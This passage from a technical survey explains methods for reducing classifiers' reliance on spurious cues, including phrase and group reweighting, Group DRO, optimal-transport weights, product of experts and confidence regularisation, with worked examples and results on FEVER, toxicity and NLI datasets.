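Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of the weights on their rewritten FEVER pairs. To build the set, they took 239 claim-evidence pairs that NSMN had classified correctly, 99 supported and 140 refuted. For each, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that stood in the same relation to each other but stated a contrary fact. Combining old and new sentences gave four pairs:

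| Claim | Evidence describes Tim Roth as | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor | English | supports |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | American | supports |
| Tim Roth is an English actor | American | refutes |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | English | refutes |

Every claim appears once with each label, and so does every piece of evidence. A classifier that ignores the evidence must give the same answer to a claim both times, so it can be right only once. The full set has 956 pairs. *Causal Walk* (2024) reused the design, using GPT-4 to build a symmetric version of PolitiHop, a fact-checking dataset that requires several pieces of evidence.

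The guarantee holds only while the four pairs stay together. In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) used 316 claims from the set without their evidence. They matched claims by wording and found a near-identical claim with the opposite label for 228 of them, but none for the other 88. On those 88, a simple classifier had an AUC of 0.60, where chance is 0.50. On the matched claims its AUC was 0.36, below chance, because it had often trained on one claim and was then tested on the near-identical claim with the opposite label. The matching was approximate, and a looser threshold would have left only 24 claims unmatched.

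### What the weights achieved

On the training data, the weights almost entirely cancelled the link between the top ten phrases and the label "refutes". The share of claims containing "did not" that were labeled "refutes" fell from 0.83 to 0.35, close to the ideal of one third, and the shares for the other nine phrases ended between 0.30 and 0.35. Such changes require large weights. To bring "yet to" down from 0.90 to 0.33, claims containing the phrase that had other labels must have weighed about 18 times as much, on average, as those labeled "refutes".

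The effect on accuracy was much smaller. ESIM is an older network that does not use BERT's pretraining.

| Test set and training | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Development set, unweighted training | 80.8% | 86.2% |
| Development set, weighted training | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| Generated pairs, unweighted training | 55.9% | 58.3% |
| Generated pairs, weighted training | 59.3% | 61.6% |

Some loss on the development set is expected, since the cues still work there. But before reweighting, BERT scored 28 points lower on the generated pairs than on the development set, and the weights recovered only 3.3 of those points. Either the phrases caused only part of the failure, or BERT kept using them after the weights had balanced the data.

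The gain itself is also uncertain, because it amounts to at most 32 pairs. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, trained BERT from five random starting points and found a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a later version of the test. Luck is a less likely explanation because two different networks improved by about the same amount. However, a table in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists Schuster and colleagues' method at only 57.5% on the symmetric test, one point above an unweighted BERT. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports gains of 9.8 and 7.5 points for two methods that use a second model, trained on claims alone, to identify the bias.

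Adding real counterexamples may help more than giving heavier weights to the few already in the training data. Thorne and Vlachos added about 700 symmetric pairs to FEVER's training data, and BERT's accuracy on the remaining symmetric pairs rose from 74.8% to 79.2% without lowering its accuracy on FEVER. Training on FEVER first and then on the added pairs raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs to 87.1% but lowered it on FEVER from 86.9% to 78.8%. With a penalty on changing the parameters that mattered most for FEVER, accuracy was 82.2% on FEVER and 85.1% on the symmetric pairs. The comparison favours the extra data, though, because it came from the same source as the test pairs.

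### Overlapping phrases and cues that are not phrases

A weight applies to a whole text, so it can't correct one phrase without affecting the others in that text. For example, giving more weight to a supported claim that contains both "did not" and "united states" helps to balance "did not", which is linked to the "refutes" label. But it also raises the share of "united states" occurrences that are in supported claims, which is already 64%. The objective can therefore only be used to look for the best compromise between phrases. Its sum counts every phrase equally, whether the phrase occurs in two claims or in thousands.

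Balancing short phrases can leave longer ones predictive. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but each pair of words determines the label. A classifier could memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove the only information it could use to learn what "not" does. If developers balanced every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, the classifier could learn nothing about the labels from the text.

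Weights based on phrases do not address cues that are not phrases, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis, the cue to entailment that had the largest effect in *UNMASK*. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested BERT on HANS, a challenge set in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. BERT got 99.2% of the pairs right when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 12.9% when it did not. It got 82.5% right when the hypothesis did not follow in ordinary MultiNLI pairs with high overlap, so unfamiliar grammar in HANS probably explains much of the failure. Word overlap still matters in fact-checking, where Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, found that reliance on it was the dominant error of a small language model on general claims. Counts of individual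 words can likewise miss mentions of identity that are spread over many different terms.

### Should any single word predict a label?

The objective treats every link between a phrase and a label as a fault. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend a similar view in *Competency Problems*. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, makes any label more likely than another, and they argue that all language understanding tasks should meet this condition. In their example, the word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also be negated or sarcastic and would not judge a review by that word alone. In their view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers use a word, and a classifier that relies on it has not shown that it can combine words into a meaning.

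They also explain why collecting more data does not help. Suppose equal numbers of positive and negative texts contain some word, but the people building a dataset discard a fraction $r$ of the negative ones. For every positive text with the word, $1-r$ negative ones remain, so positive texts make up $1/(2-r)$ of those with the word. If $r$ is 0.5, that share is 67% however many texts they collect, and a larger dataset only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

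Gardner and colleagues measure the imbalance by how many standard errors a word's share lies from the balanced value. In SNLI, the 42% share for "in the" over 33,127 occurrences is more than 30 standard errors above one third, so chance does not explain it. Even such mild imbalances may influence a classifier. When the researchers fed single words to a network trained on SNLI, the 50 words most strongly tied to "contradiction" by this measure raised the predicted probability of that label by 12.5 percentage points more than the 50 least tied. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect within a sentence could differ.

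Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that words can predict labels even in data that no one has biased. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, "amazing" would be uninformative only if people wrote "wasn't amazing" as often as "was amazing". In Eisenstein's example, "pizza" might also be correlated with positive reviews, because most reviewers like pizza. The correlations alone do not show that replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

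Joshi and colleagues express the distinction as two probabilities. For a given feature and label, the probability of necessity is the chance that a text with both would lose the label if the feature were changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if the feature were added. A film director's name scores low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a classifier has to use it together with the words around it.

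They then tested whether balancing works equally well for irrelevant and necessary features. The irrelevant feature was "!!", added to some MultiNLI hypotheses, and the necessary one was word overlap between premise and hypothesis. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained a network only on examples with the feature, and tested it on examples without the feature. The network did about equally well with and without the exclamation marks. After training on high-overlap pairs, it did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially those in which the hypothesis followed from the premise. The training data had no link between overlap and label, but the two kinds of pair require different knowledge. Learning from a high-overlap pair that "the whole week" means "the entire week" does not help with a low-overlap pair that depends on knowing that northern Canada is cold.

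Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" is useful when the only goal is to classify reviews accurately, but their condition is meant for testing whether a machine understands language. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that understanding language itself requires default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, because most texts leave much of their context unstated. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where preventing harm is a reason to stop a model from learning the default.

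That exception covers "gay" in a toxicity classifier but not "idiot", and the objective of Schuster and colleagues would cancel the link between each word and the label. Mozafari and colleagues applied the method to hate speech data, where slurs raise the same problem. Developers who want to keep legitimate evidence would have to restrict the sum to phrases that someone has judged misleading.

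## Weights from the frequencies of groups and labels

Developers who want to correct only misleading words first need a list of them. Dixon and colleagues listed 51 common identity terms by hand and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Queer" was heavily overrepresented, appearing in 0.30% of toxic comments and 0.06% of all comments. "Atheist" was slightly less common in toxic comments than overall and needed no correction.

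They used this comparison to choose their extra harmless passages. For each of the most overrepresented terms, they added enough passages to match the balance of toxic and non-toxic texts in the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of text lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their network was sensitive to length. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They had 1,000 of the passages labelled, and 99.5% were harmless.

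Dixon and colleagues also trained a control classifier with the same number of randomly chosen passages. Its differences in false positive rates summed to 77.72, slightly higher than the original classifier's. The improvement with the chosen passages therefore came from their identity terms, not from the extra data. But few collections are as reliably harmless as an encyclopedia, and a random batch of tweets could not be assumed harmless. Weighting the existing texts can restore the balance without adding new ones.

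### A dataset as a biased selection

Kamiran and Calders, who worked on discrimination in data mining generally, describe several ways to prepare biased data before training. Developers can remove the sensitive attribute, change some labels, resample the examples or "reweigh" them. The software documentation in Holistic AI's *Reweighing* gives their weight as the expected probability of a combination of group and label, divided by its observed probability. The expected probability is what the combination would have if group and label were unrelated. For group $z$ and label $y$, the weight is

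$$w(z,y) = \frac{P(z)\,P(y)}{P(z,y)} = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid z)}$$

In toxicity data, $z$ can be the identity terms in a comment. A combination that is more common than expected gets a weight below 1.

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) derives the same weight by modelling how the data became biased. The model starts with a fair population of comments, with probabilities $Q$, in which toxicity is independent of whether a comment mentions an identity. A biased process then selects some comments ($S=1$) to form the dataset, with probabilities $P$, and discards the rest. The derivation relies on four assumptions.

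| Assumption | Meaning | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| $P(\cdot) = Q(\cdot \mid S=1)$ | The dataset is the selected part of the fair population | Wrong labels, because selection only discards comments |
| $Q(y \mid z) = Q(y)$ | In the fair population, toxicity is equally common for every identity | Real differences in how much abuse accompanies each identity |
| $Q(S=1 \mid x,y,z) = Q(S=1 \mid y,z) > 0$ | The chance of selection depends only on label and identity, and is never zero | Selection by topic or search term; combinations with no examples |
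| $P(z) = Q(z)$ | Selection does not change how common each identity is | Deliberately collecting more comments about one group |

By Bayes' rule, the share of label $y$ among the dataset's comments with identity $z$ is

$$P(y \mid z) = \frac{Q(S=1 \mid y,z)\,Q(y \mid z)}{Q(S=1 \mid z)}$$

Toxicity is equally common for every identity in the fair population, so $Q(y \mid z)$ is just $Q(y)$. Selection leaves the frequency of each identity unchanged, so $Q(S=1 \mid z)$ is just $Q(S=1)$. Rearranging gives

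$$w = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y \mid z)} = \frac{Q(S=1)}{Q(S=1 \mid y,z)}$$

A comment's weight is therefore the average chance of selection divided by that comment's chance. If harmless comments containing "gay" were half as likely as average to enter the dataset, each one counts twice. The extra weight makes up for the missing comments only because selection did not depend on anything else in the text. Under these assumptions, the weighted loss on the biased dataset equals, on average, the unweighted loss on the fair population.

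$Q(y)$ is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues set it to the label's overall share of the dataset, $P(y)$, which gives Kamiran and Calders's formula. The assumption about the frequency of identities matters least. Zhang and colleagues show that even without it, any given text has the same probability of being toxic in the weighted data as in the fair population, as long as the identity is visible in the text.

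### A thousand comments

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments contain an identity term, and 60 of those are toxic. Of the other 900, 90 are toxic. Toxic comments then make up 15% of all comments but 60% of those with an identity term, so a toxic comment with an identity term gets a weight of 0.15/0.60 = 0.25.

| Comments | Number | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with identity term | 60 | 0.25 | 15 |
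| Harmless, with identity term | 40 | 2.125 | 85 |
| Toxic, without | 90 | 1.5 | 135 |
| Harmless, without | 810 | 0.944 | 765 |

By weight, both sets are now 15% toxic (15 of 100 and 135 of 900), so the identity term no longer predicts the label. Schuster and colleagues instead use an objective that pushes every phrase towards an equal split between the labels.

The cost is that a few comments now dominate their set. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of the same precision, if all the examples are equally variable. For the 100 comments with an identity term it is

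$$\frac{100^2}{60 \times 0.25^2 + 40 \times 2.125^2} \approx 54$$

The other 900 comments have an effective size of about 876. The loss in effective size grows quickly as counterexamples become scarcer. If only 5 of the 100 comments had been harmless, each of those 5 would need a weight of about 16, and the effective size of the 100 would be between 7 and 8.

Developers could reach the same balance by dropping comments. Keeping all 40 harmless comments with an identity term but only 7 of the 60 toxic ones leaves 47 comments, slightly fewer than the effective 54. Adding texts, as Dixon and colleagues did, would discard nothing but require 300 new harmless comments with an identity term.

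### Results on tweets and comments

Real comments mention identities in many combinations, some too rare for reliable counts. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated $P(y \mid z)$ with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They trained it on part of the data and applied it to the rest, then rotated the parts. For the two comment datasets, $z$ also included the length of the comment.

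They used three datasets: 12,097 of the Waseem tweets, labelled sexist or normal; 159,686 Wikipedia comments; and about 1.8 million comments from CivilComments. For comparison, they added gender-swapped copies of tweets to the first dataset and extra harmless texts to the other two. The last two columns of the table give differences summed over identity terms, again measured on artificial sentences.

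| Dataset | Training | AUC, held-out texts | AUC, artificial sentences | False positive differences | False negative differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Ordinary | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| | Swapped copies | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| | Weighted | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Wikipedia | Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| | Extra texts | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
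| | Weighted | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
| CivilComments | Ordinary | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
| | Extra texts | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| | Weighted | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

(Dixon and colleagues' own figures for Wikipedia are ten times as large, apparently because they summed the results of ten trained networks.)

On the Wikipedia comments, the weights did slightly better than the extra passages. Swapping equalised errors on the tweets better than weighting did, but it lowered the AUC on the artificial sentences. It can also produce nonsense such as "He gives birth", and it is impractical when there are dozens of identities to swap.

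A classifier that gives every sentence the same label would have the same error rates for every identity, so the size of the error rates also matters. On CivilComments, weighting cut the overall false positive rate on the artificial sentences from 3.5% to 0.1%, which left little room for differences between identities. The classifier also missed fewer toxic sentences (6.1%, down from 6.8%), so it had not simply become more lenient. The reduction in false negative differences on CivilComments was not statistically significant. All of these networks were small and lacked BERT's pretraining, and the artificial sentences are much simpler than real comments.

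### Balancing the authors

Groups can also depend on who wrote a text. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) predicted people's professions from online biographies labelled with the person's gender. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) reports that 87% of nurses in these data are female and 90% of surgeons are male. A classifier can therefore use signs of gender as evidence of profession and miss many female surgeons.

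Han and colleagues wanted the classifier to recognise men and women in each profession equally often, so they gave the two genders equal total weight within each profession. With 87 female and 13 male nurses, each woman would get a weight of 50/87, or 0.57, and each man 50/13, or 3.8. They compared this with "joint balance", which gives every combination of gender and profession the same total weight. The three schemes give very different weights to the 1,000 comments above.

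| | $P(y)/P(y \mid z)$ | Equal groups within each label | Joint balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with identity term | 0.25 | 1.25 | 4.17 |
| Harmless, with identity term | 2.125 | 10.6 | 6.25 |
| Toxic, without | 1.5 | 0.83 | 2.78 |
| Harmless, without | 0.944 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Toxic share of weight in both sets | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Effective size of all 1,000 | 901 | 204 | 296 |

All three schemes remove the link between the identity term and the label. Kamiran and Calders's weights change the data least because they keep each group's total weight the same. The other two schemes raise the share of the total weight on comments with an identity term from a tenth to half.

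### Dropping, resampling or upweighting

Han and colleagues applied their schemes both by upweighting examples and by dropping them. The gap in the table summarises, across professions, the difference between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier identified correctly.

| Training on biographies | Examples | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
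| Equal genders per profession, upweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Equal genders per profession, dropping | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Joint balance, upweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Joint balance, dropping | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Dropping examples worked better than weighting them when it left 37,000 biographies, and worse when it left only 5,000. The first result is surprising because dropping discarded 86% of the data. One possible reason is that a few examples with very large weights make the training steps erratic, while dropping gives every remaining example the same influence.

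Resampling means drawing training examples at random, with repeats, in proportion to their weights. A rare example then appears in more training steps instead of causing a few very large steps, but resampling adds no information because the repeats are copies.

Han and colleagues also tested a sentiment classifier on AAE-aligned and White-aligned tweets. Balancing the data by dropping tweets raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0% and cut the gap between the dialects from 31.0 to 21.5. They then added the tweet author's group as an input. With unbalanced data, the gap rose to 65.2 because the classifier could use the group to predict the label. With balanced data, the gap fell to 13.8 and accuracy was 74.9%. Information about dialect seems to help a classifier interpret a tweet once dialect no longer predicts the label. However, this version requires the author's group for every new tweet it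 classifies.

### Weights that follow the losses

Weights based on frequencies stay fixed throughout training, even if a rare group turns out to be easy or a common one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights as training proceeds. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $L_g$ for the average loss in group $g$. Training starts with equal group weights $q_g$. Each step multiplies every $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The constant $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.9 and 0.2. With $\eta = 1$, which is large enough to make the change visible, the weights become 0.67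 and 0.33. The first group's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is higher.

Sagawa and colleagues used six groups on MultiNLI, one for each combination of label and presence of a negation word. The smallest, entailments with a negation, had 1,521 training pairs, less than 1% of the total. When they stopped training early, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. After longer training, Group DRO had almost no effect, because the network had fitted nearly every training example and the loss was already low in every group.

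They also propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. A network's accuracy on new data tends to fall further below its training accuracy for small groups, so a low training loss is weaker evidence that the network will classify new examples from those groups correctly. In the 1,000 comments, the added term would be 4.5 times as large for the 40 harmless comments with an identity term as for the 810 without one.

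### Group DRO on large language models

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models assigned codes such as "shared decision" to messages between patients and clinicians, and extracted the words that justified each code. The nine main codes were the groups, and the training set had only 1,268 sentences.

With so few examples, a single training step may include one message from a group or none, so the group's measured loss varies widely between steps. *STaR-DRO* replaces that loss with a running average and compares it with the average for the groups in the current step. Its update can also set a group's $q_g$ to exactly zero, which the exponential formula cannot do. It then converts $q_g$ into a multiplier between 1 and a fixed ceiling, which gives hard groups extra weight.

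| F1 for the main codes | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Standard Group DRO made the three smaller models worse, while *STaR-DRO* improved every model except the smallest. The limit on the multipliers seems to matter, because without it the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.55 points below ordinary fine-tuning instead of 1.13 above. The groups here are labels, not combinations of a label and a spurious cue. The experiment therefore shows that the method can help with rare or difficult categories, but does not test whether it reduces a model's reliance on spurious cues.

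### Group labels for validation data only

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example and gives all examples in a group the same weight. Liang, Hsieh and Lee, in *A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification*, similarly criticize Kamiran and Calders's method for considering only the sensitive attributes. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compute a separate weight for each training example and need group labels only for a smaller validation set.

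1. The researchers build a reference set of 7,111 validation comments that go against the usual pattern: harmless comments that mention an identity and toxic ones that do not.
2. BERT, without any fine-tuning, turns every training and reference comment into a list of numbers. The distance between two lists measures how different the comments are.
3. For each label, an algorithm finds the cheapest way to move the total weight of the training comments onto the reference comments, where moving weight further costs more. This is the optimal transport problem.
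4. The solution includes a number $f_i$ for each training comment, which measures how much the total cost would change if that comment carried slightly more weight. The comment's weight in training is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are.
5. The researchers rescale the weights so that both labels have the same total, cap the largest ones, and train the classifier once.

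A comment gets a low weight if it is unlike the reference comments, or if it shares the same few reference comments with many similar training comments. Optimal transport accounts for both factors. On Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 76.7% for weights based only on distance to the nearest reference images.

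On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 58.6% for ordinary training and 69.0% for Group DRO, which also used group labels for the training data. The best competing method that used only validation labels reached 72.9%. Most of the figures for competing methods come from other papers, so differences of a point or two mean little. Some of the gain probably comes from giving toxic and harmless comments equal total weight, since Jo and colleagues note that the main imbalance in these groups is that toxic comments are scarce.

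The method has a clearer advantage when training labels are wrong. A mislabelled example usually has a high loss, so Group DRO can give more weight to groups with many wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 52.2% for Group DRO but only to 85.3% for optimal transport. On CivilComments the figures were 50.1% and 63.1%, and another method, which refits only the last layer, did just as well, at 63.3%.

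### Who supplies the group labels

The cheapest way to get group labels is to use a word list, like the one Dixon and colleagues wrote. Software can apply the list to millions of comments, but the list misses any identity that it omits or that a comment describes in other words. Human annotation, which Borkan and colleagues used for part of CivilComments, catches more of these mentions but is more expensive.

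Neither approach can identify the author, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that datasets normally lack this information. The dialect labels for their tweets are only estimates based on the wording.

Jo and colleagues' results suggest that a few labels can be enough. On Waterbirds, cutting the reference set from 599 images to about 60 lowered worst-group accuracy by only about one point. But someone still has to decide which groups matter, and the researchers leave open what happens when the validation set contains no examples of a group. The next section covers other methods, which estimate weights without group labels for the training data.

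### When rates of abuse really differ

In Jo and colleagues' counts for CivilComments, 31% of the training comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians. Biased selection or biased labelling could produce such a difference. The difference could also be real, because people may post more abuse about some groups than others. The weight formula is the same in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues describe their fair population as an ideal world without discrimination, but a moderation tool has to work on the comments people actually post.

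Suppose that 60% of the comments with an identity term on some website really are toxic, as in the 1,000 comments above. The weights divide the odds of toxicity for those comments by 2.125/0.25, or 8.5. A comment with an 80% chance of being toxic has odds of 4 to 1. After reweighting, the classifier puts the odds at 0.47 to 1, a 32% chance, and doesn't flag the comment. It also flags fewer harmless comments, but it misses more of the abuse directed at the group that the weights were meant to protect.

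Multiplying the odds by 8.5 again would restore accurate probabilities, but it would also restore the classifier's reliance on the identity term. Developers have to choose between inaccurate probabilities and reliance on the term, and they cannot settle that choice from the training data. They can, however, check whether the difference is real by carefully labelling a random sample of the website's comments.

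Different rates of toxicity also affect how to measure fairness. Zhang and colleagues prove that if toxicity is equally common in every group, a classifier with equal error rates across groups also flags the same share of each group and has the same precision for each. This no longer holds when the rates differ. Consider a classifier that catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whatever identity they mention. If 60% of one group's comments are toxic, the classifier flags 50% of that group's comments, and 96% of the flagged comments are toxic. If only 10% of another group's comments are toxic, it flags 12.5% of that group's comments, and 64% of the flagged comments are toxic.

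## Weights from a model that relies on the cues

The weights described so far depend on counts of phrases or groups, so developers have to know what to count. They can instead train a second classifier that has little to rely on except the cues. For example, Schuster and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on FEVER claims without the evidence. When it labels a claim correctly, the wording of the claim was probably enough to predict the label.

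A classifier that relies on the cues is called a bias-only model. If it gives an example's correct label a high probability, the main model can learn little from that example beyond the cue, so training reduces the example's influence. If the probability is low, the example may be a counterexample and keeps its influence. After training, developers use only the main model.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built a bias-only model for MultiNLI from five measures of word overlap, such as whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The model can therefore capture cues that are not phrases.

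### Reweighting and debiased focal loss

Let $p_b$ be the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label, and $p$ the main model's probability for the same label. The simplest method multiplies each example's loss by $1-p_b$. Debiased focal loss, from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, raises this weight to a power:

$$(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\,(-\log p)$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives the simple weight. The researchers used 2.

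| $p_b$ | Weight, $\gamma = 1$ | Weight, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the cue gives the answer) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 (the cue misleads) | 0.9 | 0.81 |

With $\gamma = 1$, an example in the bottom row counts 9 times as much as one in the top row, and with $\gamma = 2$, 81 times as much.

These weights help only if $p_b$ varies between examples. Clark and colleagues gave MultiNLI examples an artificial marker that almost never matched the correct label, so it ruled out one of the three labels, leaving two. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% nearly every time, so the weights were almost equal. Reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy on test pairs with random markers, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 78.9% for a network trained with random markers.

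### Product of experts

A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label $k$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

Here $p_k$ comes from the main model and $b_k$ from the bias-only model. Training minimises the cross-entropy of the combined prediction $\hat p$, but adjusts only the main model.

Each training step pushes up the main model's score for the correct label, and the size of the push is 1 minus that label's probability in the loss. This probability comes from the main model alone in ordinary training, and from the main and bias-only models combined in a product of experts. Suppose a FEVER claim contains "did not", and the bias-only model gives a probability of 0.9 to "refutes" and 0.05 to each of the other two labels.

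| Correct label | Main model's probability for it | Combined probability | Push, ordinary training | Push, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refutes | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| supports | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| supports | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

In the first row, the bias-only model has already made the combined prediction nearly right, so the main model has little left to learn. In the last row, the main model is right and gives each wrong label a probability of only 0.05, but training keeps updating it because its prediction has to outweigh the bias-only model's mistake. If the bias-only model gave every label the same probability, the updates would be the same as in ordinary training.

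The method has a justification in probability theory. If the cue and the rest of the text are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{label}\mid\text{text}) \propto P(\text{label}\mid\text{rest})\,\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{label})}$$

The bias-only model supplies the part of the prediction that depends on the cue, so the main model learns the part that depends on the rest of the text. The labels in MultiNLI are equally common, so Clark and colleagues could ignore $P(\text{label})$.

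However, independence often fails. In another test with artificial markers, a second marker indicated when the first was unreliable. In those cases, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model, and gave the label suggested by the first marker an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would give it 33%. Letting the network learn how much weight to give the bias-only model fixed this, but on some real datasets the network learned to give it almost none. Preventing that required a penalty, whose strength the researchers chose using the test data.

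### Confidence regularisation

All these methods discard some of what a model could learn from examples that can be solved using the cues. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) keep every example but make the target labels of these examples less certain.

1. They train a "teacher", a network identical to the main model, in the ordinary way and record its probabilities $t_k$ for each training example.
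2. They flatten those probabilities according to $p_b$:

$$s_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-p_b}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-p_b}}$$

3. They train the main model to reproduce $s$ instead of the original label.

Suppose the teacher gives the three labels 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the first is correct. With $p_b = 0.1$ the targets barely change, to 0.93, 0.04 and 0.03. With $p_b = 0.9$ they become 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28. The first label still has the highest target, but the main model no longer gains from being confident about it.

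### Early results and their cost

The researchers tested these methods on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, using bias-only models built on the same cue. All the figures are for BERT.

| Source | Training | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| | Weight $1-p_b$ | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| | Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* | Ordinary | 61.9% | 84.5% |
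| | Product of experts | 66.3% | 84.2% |
| | Debiased focal loss | 69.3% | 84.0% |
| Utama and colleagues | Ordinary | 61.1% | 84.3% |
| | Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 84.3% |

In half of the HANS pairs, the hypothesis follows from the premise. *Learning from others' mistakes* reports that ordinary BERT got 98.1% of these right but only 26.7% of the others, while Clark and colleagues' product of experts got 64.7% and 71.2%. The product of experts answered "entailment" far less often, so its loss on the first half offset much of its gain on the second. The average over both halves doesn't show this shift.

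Results on the symmetric FEVER pairs were less consistent. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* reports a 9.8-point gain from a product of experts, but Utama and colleagues measured only 3.8 points with the same method, to 61.7%. In that comparison, Schuster and colleagues' phrase-based weights also reached 61.7%, and confidence regularisation reached 60.5%. On a later version of the test, the three methods gained only one to two points. The effect on performance with ordinary FEVER data is also unclear. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* gives 86.5% for the product of experts, half a point above ordinary training, while *Learning from others' mistakes* lists the same result as 84.5%. Utama and colleagues found a loss of 2.5 points.

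The drawback is greater when the cues alone predict most of the training labels correctly. In the Quora Question Pairs dataset, the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and word overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of the training pairs. PAWS is a challenge set of question pairs that share most of their words.

| Accuracy | Ordinary | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
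|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS, not duplicates | 9.8% | 49.9% | 19.8% |
| PAWS, duplicates | 96.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |
| Quora, duplicates | 88.4% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Confidence regularisation lost less here but also gained much less. So many pairs could be solved from the cues that most of its training targets were close to uniform, which gave the network little to learn from.

A bias-only model also protects only against the cues it captures. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation*, a product of experts aimed at cues in the hypothesis scored 60.4% on HANS, no better than ordinary training. Adding a second bias-only model for word overlap raised the score to 68.0%, but this required knowing about both cues in advance.

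### Bias-only models without a list of cues

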